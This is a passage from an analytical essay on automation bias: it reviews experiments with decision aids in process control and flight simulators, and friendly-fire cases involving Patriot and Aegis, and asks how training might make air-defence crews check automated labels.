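The size of the effect is less certain. The 95% confidence interval for the error rate runs from about 44% to 97% in the warned-only group and from 2% to 52% in the exposed group. The exposed group's interval matches the one for the Patriot fratricide rate because both rest on two cases in eleven. The observed gap between the groups is 62 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 19 to 81 points by Newcombe's method, a standard one for small samples. Exposure could therefore help modestly or almost eliminate the error.

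If one more student in the warned-only group had noticed the fault and one more exposed student had missed it, the misses would have been 7 of 10 against 3 of 11, and the one-tailed probability would have risen to about 0.06, above the usual 0.05 threshold. With so few students, an armed force would be unwise to plan on the observed drop in misses from 80% to 18%.

### Exposure to one kind of failure did not carry over

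Experiencing missed alarms had no measurable effect on how the students treated diagnoses. Both groups opened about 60% of the readings they needed before accepting a diagnosis. When the aid misdiagnosed the last fault, 17 of the 23 students (74%) ordered the wrong repair, split almost equally between the two groups.

By then the aid had twice failed to raise an alarm in the test, most recently on the fault just before. If distrust spread easily from one function to another, the last fault was a good place to see it. The missed alarms also complicate the comparison of commission errors, because the warned-only group had experienced them too. The checking scores for the first nine faults are better evidence because they predate any failure in the test, and they show no difference either. Still, with about a dozen students in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a true difference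 of 30 percentage points in commission errors.

Other results are consistent with this. In the first Berlin experiment, exposure to wrong diagnoses improved trainees' checking of diagnoses but did not change their monitoring of the cabin. A later experiment outside the Berlin group trained 45 people for three and a half hours on a simulated process with automation that was fully reliable, tended to misdiagnose faults or tended to miss them. A week later, they all faced both kinds of failure. Those trained on missed faults showed very high automation bias when they met a wrong diagnosis. Misdiagnoses led to many more operator errors than misses did, and the differences in trust that training had produced disappeared during the test.

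Research on simple warning systems offers an explanation. People may comply with an alarm by acting on it, and may rely on its silence by taking no precautions. A missed fault gives them a reason to rely less on silence, but no obvious reason to doubt the alarm when it sounds. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues make a similar distinction for decision aids, linking missing advice to complacency and wrong advice to automation bias.

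Bahner and colleagues saw the result as partly good, because an operator with calibrated trust should doubt the function that fails and keep using the one that works. They concluded that training should include failures of every function the operator depends on.

Their reasoning fits a simulation in which the experimenters made the alarm and the diagnosis fail separately, but in an air-defence system these functions share sensors. Jamming that hides one aircraft from the radar may also distort the speed and height readings that the computer uses to label another. A crew that has just found an unflagged track under jamming therefore has good reason to doubt the labels as well. If crews react as the students did, they will check for more hidden tracks but go on accepting the labels. Training would have to teach them which functions fail together, which the Berlin type of failure exposure does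 not do.

Training is also difficult because automation can fail in many ways. In 2003 Patriot misidentified a British jet, turned radar interference into a missile track, and fired a launcher that its commander had only meant to prepare. If the Berlin finding holds for soldiers, practice with any one of these failures would have given little protection against the others. Hawley's team wanted varied scenarios for a related reason. Course designers can stage only the kinds of failure that someone has anticipated, and the next accident may come from a different kind.

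### People who checked and still followed the aid

In the 2008 experiment, students who caught the aid's wrong diagnosis had opened 89% of the relevant readings on earlier faults, against 49% for those who missed it, so careful checking helped. But about a fifth of the students who ordered the wrong repair, three or four people, had opened every reading needed to refute the diagnosis.

In 2012 Manzey and colleagues reported two more experiments on this question, using the same task. The first had 56 engineering students, all of whom had passed a test on the faults. Fourteen worked by hand throughout, and the other 42 had one of three versions of the aid, which ranged from one that only gave a diagnosis to one that carried out the whole repair once the student agreed. The researchers warned the aided students that the aid was highly reliable but imperfect, and it then diagnosed 18 faults correctly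 before it got one wrong.

Eighteen of the 42 aided students followed the aid's wrong diagnosis. Thirteen of the 14 students working by hand identified the same fault correctly, so the fault was not especially hard to identify. The version of the aid made no significant difference to the error rate.

These figures do not justify taking the aid away. When it was right, aided students chose the correct repair almost every time, compared with 91% for those working by hand. When it was wrong, 57% of aided students chose correctly. If all mistakes were equally serious, and people responded to the aid's errors as they did here, aided students would do better overall as long as the aid erred in fewer than about one case in five (1 − 0.43 × 0.21 ≈ 0.91). Firing on a friendly aircraft is far more serious than ordering the wrong repair, so an aid for a weapon would have to err less often than that.

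The students' checking scores had not shown a problem. Aided students opened on average 93.5% of the readings strictly necessary to verify a diagnosis, and 11 of the 18 who followed the aid's wrong diagnosis had opened all of them. The students who caught the error spent longer on each reading than they had on earlier faults, while those who followed the aid kept to their usual pace.

Manzey and colleagues suspected that these people had looked without taking in what they saw. In their second experiment, they stopped the simulation as soon as a student accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis and asked what the readings had been. Eleven of the 88 students had followed the wrong diagnosis. Six had checked incompletely. The other five had opened all the readings they needed, but four of them could not correctly report what they had seen. Three said that the nitrogen flow had been normal, as the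 wrong diagnosis implied, when it had been much too low. Only one student knew that the readings contradicted the aid and followed it anyway, and he could not clearly explain why. Of the 77 students who caught the error, only four had trouble recalling the readings.

The interviews came after the decision, so some of these students may have read the flow correctly and then misremembered it to fit the answer they had given. With four people there is no way to tell. Either way, they checked the flow without benefiting from it, so they do not fit neatly into the division Jovchevski and colleagues make between operators who never look at the contrary evidence and operators who see the contradiction and defer to the machine.

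This limits what a trainer can learn from a record of which screens a crew opened. An operator may open the flight plan for every track, as the drill requires, but no longer be reading it by the two-hundredth, and a trainer counting checks would still think the crew conscientious. A better test is to plant a label that the flight plan contradicts and see whether anybody notices.

### One early failure and its effect on later checking

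The 88-student experiment also gives the best evidence that exposure reduces commission errors. All the students practised with a correctly working aid and were told that it was imperfect. For half of them, the aid then misdiagnosed the first fault of the working session. After that it was right 5 or 20 times in a row, depending on the group, before giving a wrong diagnosis.

Of the 44 students with no earlier experience of failure, 9 followed the wrong diagnosis (20%). Of the 44 who had experienced one, 2 did (5%). The sample is much larger than in 2008, but errors were rare, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 2 to 30 percentage points. An exact two-tailed test gives a p-value just under 0.05. Manzey and colleagues reported a p-value below 0.03 from a chi-squared test, which is less reliable with so few errors. The evidence supports an effect, but not overwhelmingly.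 Because the early failure was of the same kind as the later one, the result does not show whether the effect carries over to other kinds of failure.

The researchers tracked trust and checking over two hours in the groups that received 20 correct diagnoses. Students who had seen the aid fail early rated their trust in it sharply lower. Their ratings rose slowly as the aid kept giving correct diagnoses but stayed below those of students who had not yet seen it fail. In *Misuse of automation*, an earlier conference report on the same 88 students, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey estimated that it took about 20 correct diagnoses to make up for one wrong one.

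According to the mouse log, students who saw the aid fail early opened 97% of the necessary readings, against 92% for the others, and the gap lasted the full two hours. A trainer who relied on a questionnaire would have wrongly concluded that the lesson was wearing off. The extra checking had no significant effect on how long students took to decide, which is encouraging for crews who have little time, although it amounted to only about five percentage points.

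### Tired operators checked more

Because air-defence crews work at night, it is useful to know whether tired operators rely more on an aid. The Berlin group tested this with 32 engineering students, who each worked one session during the day and another between four and eight in the morning, after more than 20 hours awake. The aid gave its first wrong diagnosis at the end of each student's second session, which was in the daytime for 16 students and at night for the other 16. Seven of the daytime group followed it, but only one of the night group did, although one would expect tired operators to rely more on the aid.

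The tired students also opened more of the necessary readings (97% against 92%) and took about three seconds longer over each diagnosis. The researchers thought the students were making up for their sleepiness by taking more care. But at night students reacted more slowly in their side task, and those who had used the most automated version of the aid had more trouble returning to manual work.

The finding counts against the idea that over-trust is just fatigue, but it is a weak basis for planning night watches. The students knew they were in a study of sleeplessness and may have tried harder because of it. They also had a fault to deal with every six or seven minutes, so their single busy night after one missed sleep was unlike the long, uneventful watches that worried Major General Vane.

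### How far the results carry to a firing crew

The participants whose backgrounds the group described were engineering students in their twenties, who received a flat payment and whose mistakes put no lives at risk. It is hard to say how lethal stakes would change the results. Fear of killing their own side might make a crew check more, as sleepiness apparently did with the students. But a crew that believes a missile is coming at it has a strong reason to accept the label and fire, a choice no student faced.

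Checking the aid was also unusually rewarding in the laboratory. Two to four readings were enough to settle most diagnoses, and when the aid was wrong, the readings plainly contradicted it. Students needed about 20 to 30 seconds to reach a correct repair order. The crew that shot down the Tornado had only one working check, and it agreed with the computer. Exposure to failure can lead operators to look for contrary evidence, but this helps only if such evidence is available.

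The aid failed far more often than a useful weapon system would. In the 2008 experiment it missed two faults in ten during practice and was wrong on three of 14 in the test. The longest run of correct diagnoses between failures was 20, over two hours. A battery could go months between wrong labels, far longer than any of the Berlin tests ran after training. Spacing failures this closely makes an experiment practical, but it also keeps them fresh in trainees' minds.

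All the groups had heard a warning that the aid could err, so the experiments measure what exposure to failures adds to a warning. Armed forces need that comparison because warning crews takes little effort and most courses would do it anyway. But neither Bahner and colleagues nor Manzey and colleagues counted how often exposed trainees rejected a correct diagnosis. Such a mistake would delay a repair in the simulator, but a weapons crew that had learned to doubt correct "hostile" labels could let a missile through.

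## Telling crews to check: the flight-simulator experiments

The Berlin experiments did not isolate the effect of a warning or an order to check. In the 1990s Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, and Kathleen Mosier, then at NASA's Ames Research Center, tested such instructions on students and commercial pilots. Airliners' computers had begun to detect faults and show pilots what to do about them, and NASA wanted to know what mistakes this would cause.

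### Students with and without an aid

*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 undergraduates flew eight short "flights" on a desktop program that imitates the monitoring work of an airline pilot. They used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target, and they had to press the right button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half the students had only the gauges and the map, while the rest also had an automated aid that announced each event and told them which button to press.

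In 100 events, the aid gave no prompt on six and a wrong instruction on six more, such as reporting that a gauge was in the red when it was not. Skitka's team had told the students using the aid that it could fail in both ways, and that the gauges and the map were always right.

The aided students failed to respond to 41% of the events that the aid did not announce, compared with 3% for students without an aid, so the events were easy to see for anyone looking. The aided students also obeyed 65% of the six wrong instructions, although the evidence against each one was on the same screen. Of the 39 students whose results Skitka analysed, nine obeyed all six and only one obeyed none.

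These students underestimated the aid. On average, they guessed that it announced 81% of events correctly, when the true figure was 94%. They still followed most of its wrong instructions, even though they already believed what a lecture on its fallibility would have told them.

Beliefs did matter when Skitka compared individual students. Those who thought the aid gave more wrong instructions obeyed fewer wrong ones, with a correlation of −0.44. (Skitka interprets this the opposite way in her commentary, saying that students who thought the aid most reliable erred least, but the minus sign in her table points to the reading here.) The correlation was stronger for responsibility, at about 0.6, with students who agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility making more commission errors.

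Overall the aid still helped. Aided students handled about 89 of the 100 events correctly and unaided students about 84, because aided students did better on the 88 events where the aid was right. Based on Skitka's averages, the aid would have had to fail on about one event in five before students did better without it, assuming all mistakes were equally serious. The threshold was nearly the same in the Berlin data.

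### Pilots and a fire that was not there

Professional pilots learn early to compare one instrument with another. In *Automation bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots who flew highly automated airliners. According to a 2000 article in the trade publication Aviation Today, the pilots made simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400, and at one point the system that reports engine trouble falsely announced a fire. While preparing the pilots, the researchers had reminded them of five other indicators that would accompany a real engine fire.

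Virtually all of the pilots shut the engine down. On a questionnaire afterwards, they answered that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. They had been reminded of this rule only hours before they shut the engine down.

They also misremembered what they had seen. Mosier (2009), in *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*, recalls that pilots justified the shutdown by citing other signs of fire the simulator had never displayed. She reports the same false memories from a second study of pilots, published in 2001. She thinks experience can be a disadvantage here because it leads pilots to see what they expect.

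The pilots themselves rated the shutdown as the riskier choice when there was no other sign of fire. They therefore can't defend it as a precaution, even though a 747 flies safely on three of its four engines and an unattended fire can destroy the aircraft. That defence would be weaker still for a missile crew, because a missile strike, unlike an engine shutdown, can't be reversed.

The NASA pilots, despite their years in the job, misremembered what they had just seen, as did a few of the Berlin students. A crew that has just fired because of a wrong label may likewise state in good faith that the flight plan and the IFF reply supported the label. An instructor debriefing the crew therefore needs a recording of the displays, as well as the crew's account, to know whether they checked.

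### Orders, lessons, prompts and a second pair of eyes

Skitka's team then used the same program to test several remedies in one experiment with 144 students. Forty-eight flew alone and 96 flew in pairs. The team told every student that the aid was highly reliable but imperfect, and that the gauges and the map were always right. The aid again missed six events and gave six wrong instructions.

The researchers gave each crew one of three briefings. The second included an order to verify, and the third included the same order with an explanation, so comparing the two tested the effect of the explanation.

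| What the students heard | Wrong instructions obeyed, out of 6 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| They could check the aid against the gauges and the map | 3.84 | 64% |
| They must check every instruction | 3.31 | 55% |
| They must check every instruction, because people over-rely on aids and make two kinds of error, which the researchers explained | 2.59 | 43% |

Skitka concluded that only the lesson on automation bias reduced commission errors, and found that none of the briefings changed omission errors. Across all the crews, students missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events, or 31%. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published the same conclusions in 2000.

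The evidence that the briefings affected commission errors is weaker than Skitka's report suggests. The report gives an F statistic of 12.80. F is the variation between the groups' averages divided by the variation within the groups, and the report's printed averages and standard deviations give about 12.6 divided by 3.4, or 3.8. The published 12.80 may be the between-group variation, printed in place of the ratio. With an F of 3.8, differences this large would arise by chance only about three times in a hundred, so the briefings probably had some effect.

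Crews who had the lesson obeyed, on average, 1.25 fewer wrong instructions out of six than crews who had the ordinary briefing, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.4 to 2.1. They obeyed 0.72 fewer than crews who had only the order to verify, but chance would produce a gap that large about one time in eight. The order alone may also have helped. Compared with the ordinary briefing, its effect lies somewhere between 1.5 fewer errors and 0.4 more, and 32 crews in each group were too few to narrow that range.

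It is also unclear what the lesson cost. Skitka reports no figures from this experiment on how often students ignored correct instructions.

Half the crews saw the word "Verify" on the screen with every instruction from the aid, but this had no measurable effect on either kind of error. The word appeared with right and wrong instructions alike, so it did not show which ones to check, and a student who checked because of it would nearly always find that the aid was right. A prompt that appears only when two sources disagree might do better, but the experiment did not test one.

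A second crew member also made no difference. If two people watched independently and each missed 31% of the unannounced events, both would miss the same event only about 10% of the time. With 48 crews of each size, Skitka's team would almost certainly have noticed such a drop, so the partners evidently did not watch independently. The co-pilot had 75 multiplication problems to solve as a stand-in for other cockpit duties, and only the pilot could press the buttons. Skitka also cites research on social loafing, the tendency to make less effort in a group than alone. In one of those experiments, people in groups of three made more than twice as many errors in spotting brief flashes on a screen as people working alone.

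NASA ran a parallel simulation with pairs of professional pilots, and automation bias persisted. That simulation had no solo pilots, so it cannot show whether the second pilot helped. The student experiment can show this, but its co-pilots were not assigned a gauge to watch or required to call out their readings. Weapon crews usually divide the work more clearly. The result gives good reason to doubt that a second soldier at the console is a safeguard merely by being there, but it provides little information about a soldier whose only task is to look for evidence against the label.

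### Making people answer for their decisions

Students who off-loaded responsibility to the aid made more errors, so making them accountable for their decisions might help. In these experiments, being accountable means expecting to have to explain one's decisions to somebody. Psychologists had already found that this expectation reduces several biases in ordinary judgments, such as giving too much weight to whatever one hears first.

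In a master's thesis, *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, Wilkins (2019) searched for tests of accountability in people who work with automation and found only two published experiments. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick ran one in 2000, separately from their crew study, and Shah and Bliss ran the other in 2017. In both, making participants accountable reduced omission and commission errors. No other remedy that Skitka's group tried reduced omission errors. A person who expects to answer for a whole watch has a reason to look at the gauges while the aid is silent, which an order to verify the aid's instructions does not provide.

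The result only partly carried over to professionals. In Mosier and colleagues' 1998 study, making pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. But pilots who felt more accountable for how they used the automation, whatever the researchers had told them, checked it more often and made fewer errors. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, had reported the same pattern in students and pilots.

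Feeling accountable and checking carefully may both be traits of conscientious people, in which case a course cannot make people check more carefully by talking about accountability. Pilots also answer for their decisions every working day, so an experimenter telling them they were accountable may have added nothing. Soldiers who can kill their own side are probably more like the pilots than the students, since every Patriot operator in 2003 knew that shooting down a friendly aircraft would bring an inquiry.

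What a crew expects to answer for probably matters more. According to a 1999 review by Lerner and Tetlock that Wilkins cites, accountability helps most when people learn of it before they decide and do not know what their audience wants to hear. An air-defence crew knows its commander well, so if the commander praises fast engagements, a crew that expects to justify itself will prepare to justify its speed. After every exercise, including those in which the label was right, commanders could ask which evidence against the label the crew had looked at.

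Decision aids may also weaken users' sense of responsibility. Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, argues that aids for systems that can harm people may act as a moral buffer between users and their actions, and that the problem worsens when users see the interface as a legitimate authority. She presents this as a possibility for designers to guard against, mainly in military systems.

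Nobody knows how long the effect of accountability lasts, and Wilkins found that most experiments were short. In his own experiment, 40 people played a computer game in which they shared resources with an automated partner. Half expected an interview afterwards, and half heard that he was not collecting data. The expectation changed how many resources people shared and how well they scored, even though no experimenter stood over them. But players had no wrong advice to catch, so the experiment is evidence about whether people stay engaged, not whether they check.

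### Whether training failed or only instructions did

Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, and this has discouraged people from expecting much of either. The direct evidence available by 2010 came mainly from Skitka and Mosier's studies of crews and from the first Berlin experiments.

That evidence supports them if "prevent" means "eliminate", because students still obeyed 43% of the wrong instructions after the lesson on automation bias. But the same experiment contradicts the sentence if it means that training has no effect, because the lesson cut commission errors by about a third. The published abstracts of the crew studies report that reduction, so the disagreement is about what "prevent" means.

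Skitka's team also probably did not train anybody in the sense a gunnery instructor would recognise. The students listened to an explanation, watched a demonstration and practised for five minutes before the test. Nothing in Skitka's description suggests that they rehearsed checking an instruction against a gauge, met a wrong instruction during practice, or heard afterwards whether they had checked. Because the experiment compared three sets of words, it provides a good deal of evidence about briefings but hardly any about drills.

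Results from Berlin, published after the review, provided the missing comparison. Students who had encountered one wrong diagnosis were less likely to follow another than students who had only been warned.

The pilots provide the best support for the pessimistic reading. They had more training than any student in these experiments, including training in cross-checking and years of practice at reading instruments, yet nearly all of them followed a false fire warning. But because the warning systems are so reliable, ordinary flying mostly gives pilots practice in agreeing with the computer. None of these studies tested pilots whom instructors had repeatedly exposed to false warnings.

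### A rule to verify before firing

If an air-defence school added one sentence to its course telling crews to verify every "hostile" label before they fire, and taught it only as a rule, the crews would easily learn it and pass a written test on it, as the NASA pilots would have. In a simulator, they might act on somewhat fewer wrong labels than before. If the school also explained automation bias, the evidence from students suggests a reduction of perhaps a third in the half-hour or so after the briefing.

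That estimate is probably generous, because Skitka's students could settle any doubt by glancing at a gauge they knew was always right. A missile crew's checks can fail, like the IFF query that went unanswered in the Tornado case, and a crew that has checked as instructed may fire on a friendly aircraft with more confidence than before.

A rule about verifying labels also doesn't prevent omission errors, because an object that the system never flags has no label to verify. Skitka's third briefing told students to monitor the gauges even when the aid was silent, but they missed as many events as the other students. Crews would need some other reason to look at the raw radar picture, such as a requirement to scan it at fixed intervals or an instructor who regularly hides something in it.

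Time pressure also makes the rule harder to follow. In a 2007 study, Mosier and colleagues gave pilots conflicting information about a fault. The pilots sensibly took longer, opened more information and double-checked it. Under time pressure, they searched significantly less thoroughly, missed relevant information and diagnosed faults less accurately. If the rule is only to "verify", a hurried crew has to work out which check to make first when it is worst at doing so. The school could decide the order in advance by ranking the checks according to how often each one exposes a wrong label and how many seconds it takes.

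Crews also need to know how to recognize a contradiction. Mosier describes the Airbus A320 that crashed into a mountain near Strasbourg in 1992. The pilots apparently meant to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees, but the autopilot was in a mode in which the setting "−33" meant a descent of 3,300 feet a minute. The two set-ups looked almost the same in the cockpit, so a pilot who followed a rule to check the setting would have seen the right digits. He needed to compare the number with the mode and know why the combination was dangerous. The Patriot tactical director lacked a similar understanding when he ordered launchers to "ready" in automatic mode.

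A drill would have to specify what the rule leaves out: which display to read, who reads it, in what order, and which reading should stop the shot. Instructors would also have to plant wrong labels often enough that crews sometimes find one. Skitka and Mosier did not test this kind of training, so their experiments are not evidence that it would fail. The US Navy rehearses identification steps of this kind on its Aegis ships.

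## Drilling identification before firing: the Navy's Aegis ships

Aegis is the combat system on US Navy cruisers and destroyers. Like Patriot, it tracks aircraft and missiles by radar, classifies them by stored rules and guides interceptors to them. Its automatic modes are also nearly the same. The Navy, however, has left more of the identification to its sailors, who rehearse the steps. Nobody has published a comparison of drilled and undrilled Aegis crews, so the evidence comes mainly from two well-documented failures, in 1988 and 2024, and from what the Navy did after each.

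### How a crew identifies a track

When the radar picks up a new track, the crew at consoles in the ship's combat information center has to label it friend, unknown or hostile. Kahn and colleagues, in their 2024 comparison of the Army and the Navy, list four kinds of evidence that sailors use: the track's position, its speed, its answer to an IFF query, and the electronic signals it gives off.

None of the four kinds of evidence is conclusive. A track on an airline route is probably an airliner, and one in the lane that returning jets use is probably a friendly jet, but an attacker can fly in either place. Speed rules out some possibilities, but a jet and a cruise missile can fly equally fast. A valid encrypted IFF reply is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but the lack of a reply is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, since an airliner cannot answer a military query and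 a friendly jet's equipment may have broken. Signals help if the ship's sensors recognise the aircraft's radar, but the pilot can switch it off.

Aegis can do this work by itself if the crew activates sets of rules that the Navy calls doctrines. One doctrine sends IFF queries to everything in a chosen area. Another labels tracks by position, speed, course and IFF reply, and a third removes tracks that look like weather or other clutter. Another setting alerts the crew to threatening targets, which they then engage by hand. In the most automatic setting, Aegis fires on anything that meets set criteria unless somebody stops it.

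The Navy still assigns several officers and enlisted sailors to identification, and they can do it manually even when the system is in an automatic mode. The decision to fire then passes up a short chain, which on the cruiser USS Gettysburg in 2024 involved the officer running the air defence, the tactical action officer, who directs the ship in combat on the captain's behalf, and the captain.

The training material also tells sailors that the equipment fails. A 1991 manual quoted by Kahn and colleagues warns that the IFF may be malfunctioning and advises a crew that gets no reply to send as many aircraft as possible to look at the contact. Telling crews to verify a contact, and why, differs sharply from what the Army taught Patriot crews before 2003. But if time is short and no correct reply comes, the manual says "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". A crew that follows this rule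 will sometimes fire on a friend whose IFF has failed.

The same manual tells sailors to train until their actions become "almost second nature". The Army had also drilled its Patriot crews, and its board of inquiry had criticised that training as rote. The two services differed in what their crews rehearsed. The Patriot sequence ended in trusting the label, whereas in the Aegis sequence people assembled the label themselves, or could do so.

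Kahn and colleagues describe the result as a bias towards the human, in contrast to the Army's bias towards the system. They base this on staffing, doctrine and training documents. They do not compare how often the two services' crews misidentified aircraft, and both services have had too few shootdowns for such a comparison to be very informative.

### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes, one of the first ships with Aegis, was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz. Its crew had been warned of a possible attack that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, USS Stark, the year before. An Iran Air Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used, and flew towards Dubai on a route over the ship. The crew mistook it for an Iranian fighter and shot it down about seven minutes after take-off, killing all 290 people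 on board.

Aegis had tracked the aircraft correctly. The ship's recordings showed it climbing steadily and sending a civilian identification code. But sailors in the combat information center reported that it was a military aircraft and was descending, as an attacker might.

The Vincennes crew did not follow the system's output, so their error was not automation bias. If they had read the altitude off the screen and believed it, they would have had good reason to hold fire. Kahn and colleagues' 2026 study classed the error as algorithm aversion, but this is less clear, because people have to take in a machine's advice before they can reject it, and by the 2024 account the crew "did not seem to recognize" what the system was showing. They expected an attack and seem to have seen one. The NASA pilots who remembered signs of fire that the simulator had never displayed made a similar mistake,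 but their false belief came from the machine, while the Vincennes crew's came from intelligence warnings, the gun battle and the memory of the Stark.

This case is weak support for verification drills because the crew did check the aircraft. They queried its IFF, watched its altitude and sent radio warnings, which the airliner did not answer. One operator reported a military IFF code, which was a false confirmation. The Navy's inquiry thought his query was probably still aimed at the area around the airport and had picked up a reply from a military aircraft there. The console showed the correct altitude, but the spoken report was wrong.

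A drill can specify which display to read and in what order, but a frightened sailor may still misread it. The drill might catch more of these errors if a second sailor had to read the same number aloud from another console, or if the first had to report the last three altitudes instead of saying "descending". Either step would slow the crew by a few seconds.

The console showed altitude as a number, so to tell whether an aircraft was climbing, a sailor had to compare numbers over time while also following a gun battle. *Machine Failing*, an article on how software contributes to military accidents, includes Vincennes among four cases in which choices made during development set up the crew to fail. Defence contractors have usually built such software in a fixed sequence, and sailors have tried it only near the end, when redesign costs too much. As a result, critical data are often hard to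 reach. The article does not absolve the crew, but if it is right, a symbol showing whether an aircraft was climbing or descending might have helped more than another hour of drill.

Kahn and colleagues conclude from the Vincennes shootdown that crews trained to be sceptical of a system can still misread it or fail to trust it when they should, particularly under extreme stress. Their best evidence that the crew was trained to be sceptical is the Navy's 1991 manual, written three years after the shootdown. The crew may have had similar training, but a later manual cannot establish that they did.

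### Teaching officers to attack their own story

After Vincennes the Office of Naval Research paid for a long research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress, or TADMUS. One strand taught crews to pass on information before the captain asked for it and to speak up about one another's mistakes. Another, led by the psychologists Marvin Cohen and Jared Freeman, taught individual officers to criticise their own assessments.

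In Cohen and Freeman's course, an officer who suspects that a track is hostile builds a story of what would have to be true if it were, including why this aircraft, from that airfield, would attack this ship, and why it would fly at this height. The officer then looks for evidence that does not fit and notes each assumption needed to explain it away. If the story needs too many assumptions, the officer tries another. To push students further, the instructor may say that an infallible crystal ball shows that their assessment is wrong, and ask them to explain how that could be.

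On the Vincennes, the exercise would have started with the aircraft's civilian code and route, both of which had to be explained away if it was a fighter. Under the method, officers should stop to think critically only if the delay is acceptable, a mistake would be serious, and the situation is unfamiliar or does not add up. This test is close to the expected-loss rule for deciding when to check an automated aid.

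Cohen and Freeman tested the course on naval officers and reported that those who took it raised more evidence against their own assessments, and more alternatives, than officers who had not. That is encouraging, because the course targets the error that a checklist does not address. But the officers worked on practice scenarios, where no lives were at stake. The experiments also dealt with officers' own mistaken beliefs about a track, so they are only indirect evidence about officers who have accepted a wrong label from a computer.

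### USS Gettysburg and the missing IFF replies

Thirty-six years after Vincennes, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a jet from its own strike group, and this time the sailors' mistake was partly that they trusted the equipment. TWZ's *F/A-18F Shot Down By Friendly Cruiser* pointed out soon afterwards that Gettysburg had one of the Navy's most modern versions of Aegis, with far better sensors and data links than Vincennes had.

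In December 2024, Gettysburg was the air-defence commander for the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman's group, which was fighting the Houthi movement in the Red Sea. On the evening of 21 December, Greenwich time, the carrier's jets attacked Houthi positions in Yemen, and the Houthis replied with drones and cruise missiles sooner than the crew had expected. Shortly before midnight, two F/A-18 Super Hornets were coming in to land. One had been refuelling other aircraft, most recently the second Super Hornet.

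*Anatomy of a Fratricide* (Shukla, 2026), an Indian Air Force officer's reading of the Navy's redacted report, gives the sequence of events. At 23:23 Gettysburg detected two incoming tracks. Both were Super Hornets. At 23:24 it radioed that it was engaging the first and fired. About 40 seconds later it fired at the second. The lead jet was flying at 300 knots, had descended to 2,000 feet and had already checked in with the carrier's approach controllers. Its crew watched the missile rise, assumed it was meant for a drone, and ejected when it turned towards them. The second pilot lit his afterburners, and the missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind him. Gettysburg targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire.

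The ship's IFF had been failing for days. The watch officer's log recorded an average of eleven faults a day in the preceding week, when a properly working system should have had none. There were five more failures and resets in the last five hours. The crew did not report these to the strike group, whose standing orders required working IFF. Link 16, the data link that shares aircraft positions among ships and jets, had also dropped out for about three hours that evening.

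According to The Washington Times (2025), the watch changed while the jets were returning, and the new operators did not know about the IFF malfunction. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) quotes the investigators as saying the crew had an "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working. Some on board also thought that all the carrier's aircraft had landed. The Super Hornets appeared as unknown instead of friendly, and the crew took them for anti-ship cruise missiles.

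A missing IFF reply is stronger evidence of a missile when the equipment is working well. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 of every 1,000 unidentified tracks are missiles, which never reply, and the other 800 are friendly aircraft. If the IFF misses 2% of friendly replies, 216 tracks will be silent and 200 of them, or 93%, will be missiles. If it misses half of the friendly replies, 600 tracks will be silent and only a third will be missiles. The display looks the same in both cases, so a sailor who has not heard about the faults will overestimate the chance that a silent track is a missile.

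Breaking Defense (2025) reports that the investigators listed the crew's over-reliance on the accuracy of the ship's technology among the causes, but put most of the blame on the captain, whose decision they called "neither reasonable nor prudent". The term automation bias fits part of what happened. The crew treated the lack of a signal from the system as information, despite what the investigators called "multiple data points" suggesting that the jets were friendly. But they were also wrong about which aircraft were still in the air, and that mistake did not come from a computer. Jovchevski and colleagues apply the term only when operators had a reasonable chance to use the contrary evidence, and it is debatable whether the crew did, with only a minute or two between detection and launch. The investigators judged the captain against all the information available to him, which is easier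 to assemble afterwards than at a console.

### A drill the strike group had hardly rehearsed

According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, a Navy officer told reporters that key crew members had not carried out the steps that would have prevented the shot. The Navy therefore had a procedure that the crew did not follow. Public accounts do not identify the missed steps, so we can't tell whether the sailors forgot them, skipped them for speed, or thought they had already done them.

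Part of the answer may be that the drill needs people outside the ship. The old manual's remedy for an aircraft that did not answer IFF was to get other aircraft to look at it, which requires working radios, data links and a shared plan. Gettysburg had sailed with the strike group on only seven of the previous 45 days, and its crew had not taken part in planning the evening's strike. Shukla found that the crew had a couple of printed slides from the briefing, but not the plan for the defending fighters or the ranges at which to hand over targets between ship and aircraft.

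The crew lacked other help too. The ship had reduced its radar coverage so that its helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before firing. The radar aircraft overhead was having trouble with its radar. A call to the carrier might have settled the matter, because its controllers were already talking to the lead jet. It is uncertain whether anyone could have made that call and got an answer in time, since some calls between aircraft and ships went unacknowledged that night.

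One strike-group official told the investigators that the joint exercise before deployment had lasted only two days, and that the group had worked through a list of tasks with no chance to try another approach when one failed. Shukla concludes that a crew can complete its individual training events and look good on paper without being ready to fight as part of a group. Hawley's team had found the same problem among Patriot soldiers who passed each task in order.

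The investigation also cited a "lack of forceful backup" on the cruiser, according to U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025). Forceful backup is the Navy's term for speaking up about a mistake, loudly and to a superior if necessary. The strike group used "command by negation", under which a subordinate commander acts unless a superior countermands him. This saves time but depends on someone being ready to say no. On the carrier, an officer saw that a track thought to be a cruise missile was friendly, and someone radioed "Stop shooting at us." The officer in charge of the watch there gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes.

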